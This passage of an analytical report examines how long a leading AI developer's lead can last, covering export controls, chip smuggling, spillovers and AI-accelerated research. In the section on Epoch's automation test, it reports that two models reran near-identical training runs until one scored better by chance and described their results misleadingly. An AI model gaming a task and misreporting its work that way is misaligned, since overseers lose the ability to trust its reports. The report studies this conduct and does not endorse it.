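When a leader and a follower each use the same share of the other's ideas, the follower benefits more, because the leader has more to copy. The leader's relative advantage grows only if a/b is greater than (L/F)², where L and F are the leader's and follower's stocks of ideas, a is the share of the follower's ideas that the leader uses, and b is the share of the leader's ideas that the follower uses. If the leader has 2.5 times as many ideas, a/b must be greater than 6.25. Even if the follower publishes everything and the leader uses all of it, the leader's relative advantage grows only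 if the follower uses less than 16% of the leader's ideas.

Research on other industries suggests that companies' secrets rarely stay completely safe. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Mark Schankerman and John Van Reenen estimated in 2013 that research by American companies was worth at least twice as much to society as to the company that paid for it. Much of the extra value went to other firms working on similar technology. But their data covers two decades, and it counts the benefit to a rival even if an idea takes three years to spread, which is too late to shorten a six-month lead.

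Epoch cites a related estimate that a company's market value rises 2% to 3% when other firms in similar fields increase their research by 10%. If that held for much larger increases, a tenfold increase in their research would multiply the company's value by 1.6 to 2 (10^0.2 to 10^0.3). Market value is a poor stand-in for a model's capability, but the estimate supports Epoch's view that spillovers alone can't make up for having a tenth of the leader's compute.

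### Secrecy, lawsuits and non-competes

The leader Kokotajlo describes, which hoards its discoveries, has to keep them private for years, and the law gives it limited help. California, where most of the leading American developers are based, doesn't enforce agreements that stop people from joining a competitor, though companies there can still sue over trade secrets. In 2017 Waymo, Google's sister company for self-driving cars, sued Uber, accusing a former Waymo engineer of downloading about 14,000 confidential files before starting a company that Uber bought. Uber settled a year later for shares worth about $245 million.

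Elon Musk's xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, alleging that OpenAI had hired xAI staff to get xAI's secrets. A judge dismissed the complaint in February 2026 because it didn't show misconduct by OpenAI itself, but allowed xAI to file a new one. Suits like this may discourage people from copying files when they leave. They do little to stop the spread of skills and general experience, which employees are allowed to take with them, and a lead of a few months could be gone before a year-long case ends.

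Non-competes can work faster where courts enforce them. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had made some departing staff in Britain wait up to a year before joining a rival. By then, much of what such a researcher knew about specific methods would be out of date, because the leading companies release new models so often, but the researcher's judgement would still be useful.

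There is good evidence that noncompete agreements keep people in their jobs. After Michigan began to enforce them in 1985, inventors there changed employers less often than inventors in comparable states, according to a 2009 study by Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming. The study doesn't show how much longer rivals took to catch up.

Secrecy has had no obvious effect on catch-up times in AI. On the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, open models now catch up with leading models faster than they caught up with o1-preview, although the leaders keep most of their training methods secret. Secrecy may still have slowed followers, because distillation and better chips were speeding them up at the same time and could have masked its effect.

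Reasoning models allow a rough comparison of how quickly methods spread when they are kept secret and when they are published. OpenAI announced o1 without explaining how it worked, and DeepSeek previewed its own version ten weeks later. DeepSeek then published its method with R1, and within days a team at Berkeley had used it to teach a small model to reason about a number game, for about $30. That task was far easier than building a frontier model, but the comparison suggests that secrecy gained OpenAI weeks or months.

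## Chips, shared hardware and export controls

A follower that has learned the leader's methods still needs chips to use them on a large scale. It can usually buy the same kinds of chips as the leader, which helps it catch up, but it can rarely afford as many. Since 2022 the United States has also limited which chips China can buy.

### The same suppliers

The leading American developers depend on a small group of hardware companies. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia designs most of the chips, and its four or five biggest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little hardware and rent most of what they use from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google therefore rents chips to Anthropic, a competitor. Google depends less on Nvidia than the other cloud companies do, because about three-quarters of its computing power comes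 from TPUs, which it designs itself (Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*).

When a better chip comes out, every developer with enough money can get it at about the same time. If the chip doubles what a dollar buys, the leader and the follower both get twice as much compute, and a tenfold gap is still tenfold. But the same gap represents less time when everyone's compute grows faster:

months behind in compute = 12 × log(ratio) / log(yearly growth)

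If compute triples every year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute has as much as the leader had 25 months ago. If compute grows fivefold every year, the lag is 17 months. Faster hardware progress can therefore shorten a lead, measured in months, without changing the ratio of the leader's compute to the follower's.

### Who has the compute

Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents. One unit is the computing power of an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. By the end of 2025, chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents worldwide (Epoch AI). According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Here are those shares as rough numbers of chips, with some companies for comparison.

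| | Counted by | Share of world total | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Location | 72% | 14 million |
| China | Location | 10% | 2 million |
| Google | Owner | 25% | 5 million |
| OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together | User | Under 20% | Under 4 million |

The rows overlap because Google owns chips in the United States and rents some of them to other developers. Google also uses its chips for search and other products, so its AI researchers have far fewer than 5 million to work with.

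The leading developers hold less than half of the world's AI chips, so a follower with enough money can still rent some. This may get harder, because Epoch expects the leading developers' share to grow. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) already own 71% of the world's AI compute, up from 63% in early 2024 (Epoch AI).

Many followers don't have enough money to buy as much compute as the leaders. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and that OpenAI spent even more. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. They would probably have less compute than their American rivals even if they could legally buy any chip.

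### Whether efficiency can make up for it

A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute could in theory keep up by using it ten times as efficiently. Epoch considers three ways to do this: inventing better methods, copying the leader's, or training on the outputs of the leader's models. Each narrows the gap only if it helps developers with little compute more than it helps those with a lot.

Having fewer chips could make a developer more inventive. It has more reason to try risky methods that might save a lot of compute, and it loses less if one fails, because its training runs are smaller. DeepSeek's memory-saving designs are an example.

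But inventing methods takes compute too. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, partly to find out whether a method that works in a small model also works in a large one. Some of the best methods, such as the Transformer design behind modern language models, save a larger share of compute as training runs get bigger. Epoch points out that OpenAI and Google, two of the richest developers, produced Transformer-based language models, the laws that predict how models improve with scale, and reasoning models.

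Epoch concludes that developers with a tenth of the leaders' compute probably can't fully make up for the shortfall, even with distillation, which helps them most. It says a breakthrough could change that.

The measured lags suggest that followers make up for much of their compute disadvantage. If capability depended only on compute, a tenfold gap in compute would put them about 25 months behind, yet the best Chinese models lag by four to eight months on broad or difficult tests. Part of the difference arises because compute budgets also cover serving customers and running experiments, so companies with very different budgets may train their best models with more similar amounts of compute. Alibaba and ByteDance are also much richer than MiniMax and Zhipu.

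### The controls in order

The US controls have both tightened and loosened since they began. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces them.

| Date | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China | Blocked Nvidia's A100 and H100, so Nvidia designed the H800 to fit the limits |
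| October 2023 | Stricter performance limits | Blocked the H800, so Nvidia designed the H20 |
| December 2024 | More controls on chipmaking equipment and on high-bandwidth memory | Made it harder for China to build its own AI chips |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted the world's countries into three tiers | None, because the Trump administration dropped it in May 2025 |
| April 2025 | Licence requirement for the H20 | Stopped H20 sales |
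| July 2025 | Reversal on the H20 | Allowed sales again |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the H200 and similar chips | Opened the way for a much stronger chip |
| May 2026 | Notice on foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies | Confirmed that they need licences too |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Restricted foreign data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies |

Chipmakers can design around a limit, as Nvidia did with the first two rules. The 2022 rule covered chips that were fast both at calculating and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the H800's connections but barely reduced its calculating speed, so Chinese developers could still train large models on it. Under the 2023 rule, slowing the connections was no longer enough. Nvidia's H20 has much less calculating power but plenty of memory, which suits it better to running models than to training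 them.

The H200 is roughly six times as powerful as the H20, according to Euronews (2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) sets out a new policy of considering each H200 application separately. Applicants must show that the sale won't leave American customers short of chips and that the Chinese buyer screens its own users. The chips must also pass independent testing in the United States, and the US government takes 25% of the price.

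CNAS (2026) estimated that this policy could let in chips equivalent to nearly 900,000 H200s, or as many as 2.3 million if the administration interpreted the rule more loosely. BIS then approved the sale of about 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips by May, out of 3.4 million that companies had asked to sell. U.S. records that a House committee released in November list these sales as "Approved, not shipped" (EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026)).

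Few H200s seem to have reached China. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) reports that ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 in the summer. Even ten deliveries of that size would add only about 5% to China's compute. Nvidia has since stopped shipping H200s to China, according to AsiaOne's *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026).

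The American rules are only one reason for the small numbers. China also requires import licences, and most of each company's American allowance has to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). The Chinese government wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips, and might have limited imports even without American export controls.

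As of December 2026, supplying Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips to any company with a Chinese parent still requires a licence, wherever the company operates. The H200 is legal to sell with a licence but isn't selling. The remote-access rule has been in force since 19 November. Another rule, which would extend restrictions on blacklisted companies to their affiliates, is on hold until 10 January 2027, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026).

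### Smuggling

Chips are small, valuable and easy to resell. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on someone being able to check who uses a chip after its sale and notice if it passes through a third country, but the controls provide no way to do either.

Epoch estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all the compute in China. If China had about 1.3 million other H100-equivalents, smuggled chips made up between 18% and 55% of the total. Any assessment of how well the controls work has to start from this very uncertain estimate.

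Customs records offer a partial check on Epoch's estimate. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch considers the difference consistent with smuggling, but customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port. If each H100-equivalent and its share of a server cost $40,000, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 80,000 H100-equivalents. That is an eighth of Epoch's median estimate, so the rest would have to come by other routes.

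In the best-known case, Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, reportedly made deals with Nvidia worth $12 billion, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). At the same assumed price, $12 billion would buy about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia says it voluntarily stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, without a formal government warning.

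On 1 December 2026, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's former chief executive, answered questions from two House committees for 11 hours. His prepared statement said that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. By the end of the day, he had agreed that some Nvidia chips had reached China illicitly, according to Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on one of the committees (Gioino 2026, in *Troubling and potentially telling*). His reported admission confirms that smuggling happens, which few people doubted, but doesn't show how much.

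### Renting abroad

Until recently, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in another country instead of smuggling them. A company that couldn't buy H100s could still train a model on thousands of them in Malaysia. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that BIS decided in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export.

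Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies may also have been able to buy Blackwell chips without licences for about 18 months before the May 2026 notice. Trump administration officials dispute that the rules had this gap.

Epoch's figures for chips in China don't include chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, so they understate how much compute those companies can use. The number of rented chips is much less certain than the number in China.

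The November 2026 rule requires a licence to supply restricted chips to any data centre that will provide "significant" compute to companies that are headquartered in China or have a Chinese parent (Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026)). It also requires licences for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks diversion is more likely, though many American buyers are exempt from this requirement. Data centres that already serve Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until about 17 February 2027, to get a licence.

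The rule defines "significant" as more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is around 760 H100s. In three months at 40% of their rated speed, that many chips would perform about 2.4 × 10²⁴ operations, 60% of what Epoch thinks DeepSeek used to train R1. A company under the limit could therefore still do useful experiments but could not train a frontier model.

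A company might try to get round this by renting from several data centres. The rule counts linked data centres as one, so the company couldn't join them for a single large run, but it could probably still run separate experiments in each.

Chinese companies with approved H200s may now have trouble using them, because the Chinese government wants most of the chips to stay abroad and the US government has made it harder to use chips there.

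### Stockpiles

Chinese companies have bought chips ahead of each new rule. DeepSeek's parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, owned about 10,000 A100s before the first controls. DeepSeek then trained V3, which it released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. Selling H800s to China had been illegal for over a year by then, but companies could still use the ones they had bought earlier.

Huawei stockpiled parts for its Ascend chips. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies reported in March 2025 that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC had made more than two million Ascend processors for companies secretly acting for Huawei, enough for about a million 910C chips, which use two each. A stockpile like this delays the effect of export controls but does not cancel it, because the owner eventually runs out or needs newer parts.

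### Chips made in China

Epoch AI reports that Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of new AI compute in China, at least by rated speed. This happened largely because official sales of Nvidia's H20 chip stopped. Epoch estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Without foreign memory, that figure could fall to about 1% by 2028.

The shortage of high-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to the processor, explains much of this. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Together, those advantages would give Nvidia's output about 100 times the total computing power of Huawei's. Even if Huawei added smuggled memory equal to ten times its domestic supply, its total would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

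Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents (Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*). That is 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Domestic chips are also harder to use because their software is buggy and poorly documented. Epoch AI therefore expects that for at least a few years, Chinese developers will prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. But they can train on domestic ones. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is technically plausible.

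### From chips to months

The number of chips kept out of China is not enough to determine how much time export controls provide for safety. The controls provide time only if having fewer chips leads to smaller training runs or fewer experiments, these result in weaker models, and Chinese developers reach a given capability later than they otherwise would have.

There is good evidence that export controls have reduced China's supply of chips. Nvidia told investors in late 2023 that China and other restricted destinations had provided 20% to 25% of its data-centre revenue. China now has about 10% of the world's AI compute, even counting domestic chips. Some of that fall would have happened anyway, because American companies began spending enormous sums on data centres. But Chinese companies wanted more chips than they were getting. They had ordered more than two million H200s for 2026 when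 Nvidia had only 700,000 in stock.

The evidence on training compute is thinner. Epoch finds that the gap between the largest American and Chinese training runs has grown, though not dramatically. The largest run doesn't always produce the best model. Epoch suspects that xAI's Grok 3 and 4 and ByteDance's Doubao Pro used their compute inefficiently.

The capability gap has stayed roughly flat on Epoch's index, but the index starts after the first export control, so researchers can't use it to compare the gap before and after the controls. Ideally, they would compare China with a similar country that faced no controls, but no other country has an AI industry like China's.

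Timing makes this even harder. Suppose Chinese developers would have tripled their stock of chips every year, but a rule halves the number they can buy.

| Years after the rule | Stock without the rule | Stock with the rule | Delay in reaching the same stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | None |
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 4.4 months |
| 2 | 9 | 5 | 6.4 months |
| 3 | 27 | 14 | 7.2 months |

Export controls have little effect at first because developers keep the chips they already have. Installing new chips, training a model and releasing it can then easily take another half-year. DeepSeek's success in early 2025 was therefore poor evidence about the December 2024 rule, and not very good evidence about the October 2023 one.

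The delay in the example also levels off at about 7.6 months. Halving the supply while letting it grow as fast as before causes a one-time setback. To widen the lag every year, the controls would have to keep Chinese compute growing more slowly than American compute.

By a rough calculation, export controls may have added between one and two and a half months to the lag in China's AI capability. If China would otherwise have had 20% of the world's compute instead of 10%, the controls have set it back by 7.6 months of growth in compute. A tenfold gap in compute, worth 25 months of growth, goes with a lag of only four to eight months in capability, and the estimate assumes that the same proportion holds for the smaller setback. Each step in the calculation is weak, and the true figure could be several times larger. But an effect of the estimated size would be very hard to see in a lag that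 has varied from four to 14 months.

Most published estimates cover how much compute China would gain from chips, rather than how many months of the lead would be lost. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. It expects this to help Chinese developers close the gap, but we can't work out by how many months from the number of chips alone. Anthropic forecasts a lead of 12 to 24 months, but its forecast also depends on stopping distillation.

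Whatever effect export controls have on training, they can't stop a Chinese developer from publishing weights it has already trained, as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes.

### Two readings of a steady lag

Critics see a steady lag as a sign that the controls have failed. American rules have tightened for most of the past four years, and Chinese models are about as close as they were. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) accepts that the rules raised costs and made chips harder to get, but describes how Chinese companies adapted with better software, models that need less compute, and chips designed to fit the limits. According to Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape*, Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. In the critics' view, the controls have given Chinese companies a reason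 to be efficient and helped Huawei win customers it would otherwise have struggled to get.

Huawei's customers may matter a great deal in the 2030s, because they pay for its research. DeepSeek's efficiency affects the size of the lead less than it seems to, because DeepSeek publishes its methods, and American developers can use them with ten times as many chips.

Supporters of the controls draw the opposite conclusion from the same record. They argue that Chinese developers might have caught up by now without the controls, because they have excellent researchers, published methods and access to American models' outputs. Epoch leans towards part of this view. It guesses that the lag has stayed steady because the overall compute gap has, and it expects American data-centre spending to widen both the lag and the compute gap in the next few years.

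Chinese developers' statements support the view that chips hold them back. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. In the technical report for V3.2, released in December 2025, DeepSeek said the model had narrower knowledge than the leading closed models because it was trained with less compute. A month later Justin Lin, then head of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research. He put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less.

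Tang Jie of Zhipu warned more broadly that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Zhipu had only just sold shares to the public, so it had little to gain by telling investors that it was falling further behind, although developers may complain of a chip shortage to win government support or excuse a disappointing model.

The controls have very likely had some effect on Chinese models. Chinese companies have ordered far more chips than they could get, rented them in other countries and bought them from smugglers, which suggests that extra chips are valuable to them. Even without the controls, though, China might not have caught up, because its developers would still have had much less money than OpenAI or Anthropic.

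The remote-access rule may be a better test than earlier rules, because a company can lose access to rented chips immediately but can keep using chips it owns for years. If data centres abroad stop serving Chinese developers in February 2027, the first models trained without those chips should appear from about that summer. A longer lag by the end of 2027 would be evidence that rented chips had mattered, though tighter defences against distillation could also lengthen the lag.

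## Whether AI-assisted research lets the leader pull away

Chips matter more to a lead once AI does part of the research, because a company can use them to run AI researchers as well as experiments. Better models then speed up the work that produces the next models, a feedback loop called recursive self-improvement. The leader might pull away because it has the best models and usually the most compute to run them on, although followers' research speeds up too.

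### A model of the feedback

Suppose a developer's speed depends only on how capable its own best model is. If A is the leader's capability and B the follower's, then

A′ = f(A) and B′ = f(B)

where f is the same rising function for both. When the follower reaches a given level, it moves at exactly the speed the leader had there, so by the lag formula the lag in time stays constant. This is true however steeply f rises. As with Kokotajlo's cars on the motorway, the two developers get further apart in capability but stay the same number of months apart.

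Followers fall further behind if the leader can do more research with the same model. Epoch AI noted in April 2026 that the richest companies can run more copies of the best AIs on their own research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stays fixed. It thought the gains so far were "maybe noticeable but not game-changing".

A simple formula shows why automation makes compute more valuable. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, assumes that labour and compute for experiments are about equally important:

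research speed ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With the same staff and ten times as much compute, a developer works about 3.2 times as fast. If AI does all the labour, the extra compute also runs ten times as many AI researchers, so the developer works ten times as fast.

Followers also gain from AI-assisted research if they can rent or download a better model than their own. Say the leader's private model is P months ahead of the best one available to others, and a follower lags the leader by L months. If P is smaller than L, the follower has better assistants than the leader had at the same level, so it gains ground. It stops gaining when its own model is as good as the one it rents, so with otherwise equal resources the lag settles at P. If P is larger than L, renting doesn't help and the lag stays at L.

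*Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot experiment by the evaluation group METR, gives a rough estimate of how much a newer assistant speeds up research. METR randomly assigned people to use Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released about four months earlier. Each person had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8 times as fast.

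By Cotra's formula, 1.8 times as much labour makes research about 1.34 times as fast. If better methods provide half of all progress and extra compute provides the other half, total progress becomes about 1.17 times as fast. A follower at the level of Opus 4.6 that rented Fable 5 would then reduce its lag by about two months a year. That estimate depends on a single task with an easily measured result, and many parts of research are harder to speed up.

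| Situation | Follower's speed relative to the leader's at the same level | Six-month lag after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Follower rents a better assistant | 1.17 | 4 months |
| Each uses its own models, with equal resources | 1 | 6 months |
| Leader runs many more AI researchers | 0.8 | 8.4 months |

### Diminishing returns and scarce experiments

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* simulates what happens once AI fully automates AI research. It holds compute constant, even for experiments, so all further progress comes from software (including algorithms, data and training techniques). AI labour grows in proportion to software quality.

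How quickly new ideas become harder to find then determines whether progress speeds up. Each doubling of software quality doubles the AI workforce. If compute for experiments were unlimited, the next doubling would arrive sooner as long as it needed less than twice as much research as the last one. If that compute is fixed, Cotra's formula implies that twice as much labour makes research only 1.41 times as fast, so progress speeds up only if the next doubling needs less than 1.41 times as much research.

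Suppose the last doubling took six months.

| Research needed for the next doubling, compared with the last | Time with unlimited experiments | Time with fixed compute |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 3.6 months | 5.1 months |
| 1.6 times | 4.8 months | 6.8 months |
| 2.5 times | 7.5 months | 10.6 months |

In the middle row, progress speeds up or slows down depending only on whether compute for experiments is scarce.

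Diminishing returns by themselves don't change the time lag, because the follower meets the same difficulties when it reaches the same level. But they do shrink the capability gap that each month of lag represents. If a compute shortage slows followers more than the leader because they have fewer chips, it also lengthens the lag.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* predicts a significant extra acceleration at about the time AI surpasses top humans across much of science and engineering. This conclusion falls between the views of people who doubt there will be an intelligence explosion and those who expect extremely rapid, sustained gains. The paper acknowledges that its results depend heavily on guesswork.

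Sceptics also point to work that AI does not speed up. An essay by Kwa, a METR researcher, considers the case where work other than coding is a strict bottleneck. If that work originally took half of researchers' time, even instant coding could only double their output. When AI makes coding faster, staff may also test more ideas without finding good ones any more often. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions.

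### Can AI do the research alone?

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had never seen. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% by a more generous count, but its method made training much slower. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

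Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and described their results misleadingly. A company using such agents would need people to check everything the agents did, which would use up some of the time saved.

The same test is also evidence about how well AI agents can copy an existing method. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 had probably seen the human method during training, and Epoch also gave Fable 5 the original paper. None of the three models matched the paper's score. Better AI should eventually help followers reproduce a leader's methods faster, but in this test agents struggled even with a published method.

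Kirgis and colleagues found a similar limit in July 2026. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of compute to answer them. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post about the study, points out that most earlier tests used narrow tasks with easily checked answers. Two papers are a very small sample, and newer models have since replaced those used in both this study and Epoch's main test.

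### Speed-ups inside the companies

An AI that fails as an independent researcher can still make human researchers much faster. The companies' own accounts differ on how much this has happened.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". Parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved. Decrypt reported that AI wrote most of the company's production code, though about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also reported that Google attributed Argon's above-trend score to more compute and investment.

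On 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the company's recent progress, though he did not claim that the process ran without people. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*).

Both statements could be true, since AI can help develop a new model without making the whole research process significantly faster. Four versions of one generation are also weak evidence of faster research. Google has commercial reasons to advertise rapid progress, and a finding that AI had automated its research could trigger stricter security rules.

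The best evidence of a large speed-up comes from METR staff who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing data on unreleased models, compute and staffing. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, based on Anthropic's own version of the ECI.

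Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other analyses of the same benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and that including other developers' models gives 1.4 times. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it.

Outsiders can't fully check whether AI-assisted research lets the leader pull away. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic explained that the information "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks rivals could learn something useful from how its research works.

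In a public document in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate only just below 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators.

Doubling overall progress takes much more than double the research labour. Cotra estimates that methods would have to improve two to three times as fast, because they are only one source of progress. By the square-root formula, that takes four to nine times as much labour. Sustaining that pace takes even more, perhaps ten times as much, because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner.

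Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold gain, which seems to agree with Cotra's figure but only weakly supports it. In May, METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and framing, and warned that people rarely give well-calibrated answers to such questions.

These results are compatible with Epoch's test because Anthropic's researchers can choose the questions and reject bad work. METR (2026) also thought it unlikely that Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November, could fully automate AI research.

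The evidence about OpenAI is thinner. Its long-running model found a better method in a public training contest, but one useful discovery doesn't show how fast the whole company is moving.

Anthropic's figure matters for its promise to delay, because a doubling of progress due to AI is one of the two ways a model can count as "highly capable" under that promise. Anthropic said when it filed to go public that it might "imminently" reach that threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. Even then, the promise applies only if Anthropic has a significant lead.

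### How far private models are ahead

Anthropic's speed-up is much easier to see in its internal models, which outsiders can't use. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that once these are included, a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace can't explain the trend. Progress in the public models alone could be explained that way.

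A leader can also have a better assistant to itself for months. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview about three and a half months before the public got Fable 5. The delay was shorter for Mythos 5.2, which METR had assessed by 23 September, nearly seven weeks before its release.

Chinese developers lag by about five months on the ECI, so a model three and a half months behind the leader's best would still be slightly better than their own. Alibaba has allegedly already used Claude for its research. An American rival two months behind would gain nothing by renting a model that old.

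Followers' own models can also be excellent research assistants in particular areas. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 on KernelBench, a test of writing efficient code for AI chips. Faster code lets a developer run more experiments on the same chips, and anyone can download K3. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models are generally getting better at such work.

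Leaders could take this advantage away by keeping their best models internal. Followers would then have to rely on their own models or on open ones. Axios reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal.

### Whether takeoff stays slow

If Anthropic alone had sped up, its lead over Chinese developers should already be growing. Anthropic began moving about twice as fast around October 2025, and by April 2026 Kimi K2.6 had roughly reached the American frontier of late 2025. Since then, Chinese developers have been matching advances that Anthropic made at this faster pace. If they progressed only at Anthropic's old pace, their lag would grow by half a month every month, or by three months between April and October 2026.

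Published measurements don't clearly show the lead growing by that much. Followers may have sped up too, or the true acceleration may be nearer 1.4 times, which would add less than two months to the lead and be easy to miss. The measurements also mainly compare released models, while much of Anthropic's advantage may be in unreleased ones.

If AI doubled the leader's pace of research and that pace then held steady, there would still be time for the lead to erode. A five-month lag would equal ten months of progress at the old pace, but followers could keep hiring, buying chips and copying for years. If the acceleration compounds, the same five-month lag becomes a growing gap in progress. Suppose the leader now moves at twice its old pace and its speed doubles every six months. It would make ten years of old-pace progress in about 18 months. A follower on the same path, still five months behind,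 would then trail by five years of old-pace progress, compared with less than eight months today.

If a leader accelerated like this, the takeoff could stop being slow even without a sudden jump. Forming a new research team, installing chips and training a model would still take months, so most of the channels that normally help followers would be too slow. The world economy might also not have doubled over a four-year period first, as Christiano's definition of slow takeoff requires.

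METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks. Cotra calculates that extending the trend would produce superintelligence within a year, but one year of faster progress at one company is very little data for that forecast. Google's October findings and the weak results of agents working alone are reasons to expect slower progress.

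## How much safety work fits into a lead of a few months

Even if AI-assisted research puts a leader far ahead in capability, the leader still has only a few months to make its systems safe before a rival catches up. Safety work can take anywhere from days to years, and nobody knows how long the hardest parts will take.

### From a lead to usable time

A leader's safety time depends on the forward-looking gap to the nearest rival that wouldn't show the same caution. The leader can't use the whole gap, because its next systems will need care too and because it may have misjudged how close the rival is:

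usable time = forward-looking gap − reserve − allowance for error

Suppose the leader is eight months (35 weeks) ahead of a foreign rival and six weeks ahead of a domestic one, and neither rival would slow down on its own. The leader keeps two weeks in reserve and also allows for error in its estimate of each lead. For the foreign rival, seven weeks is a reasonable allowance, because when scaling01 forecast how long Moonshot would take to match Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, the low end of the 90% interval was about seven weeks below the central estimate of 8.6 months. For the domestic rival, the allowance is two weeks, which is a guess.

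| | Leader slows down alone | Both domestic companies slow down |
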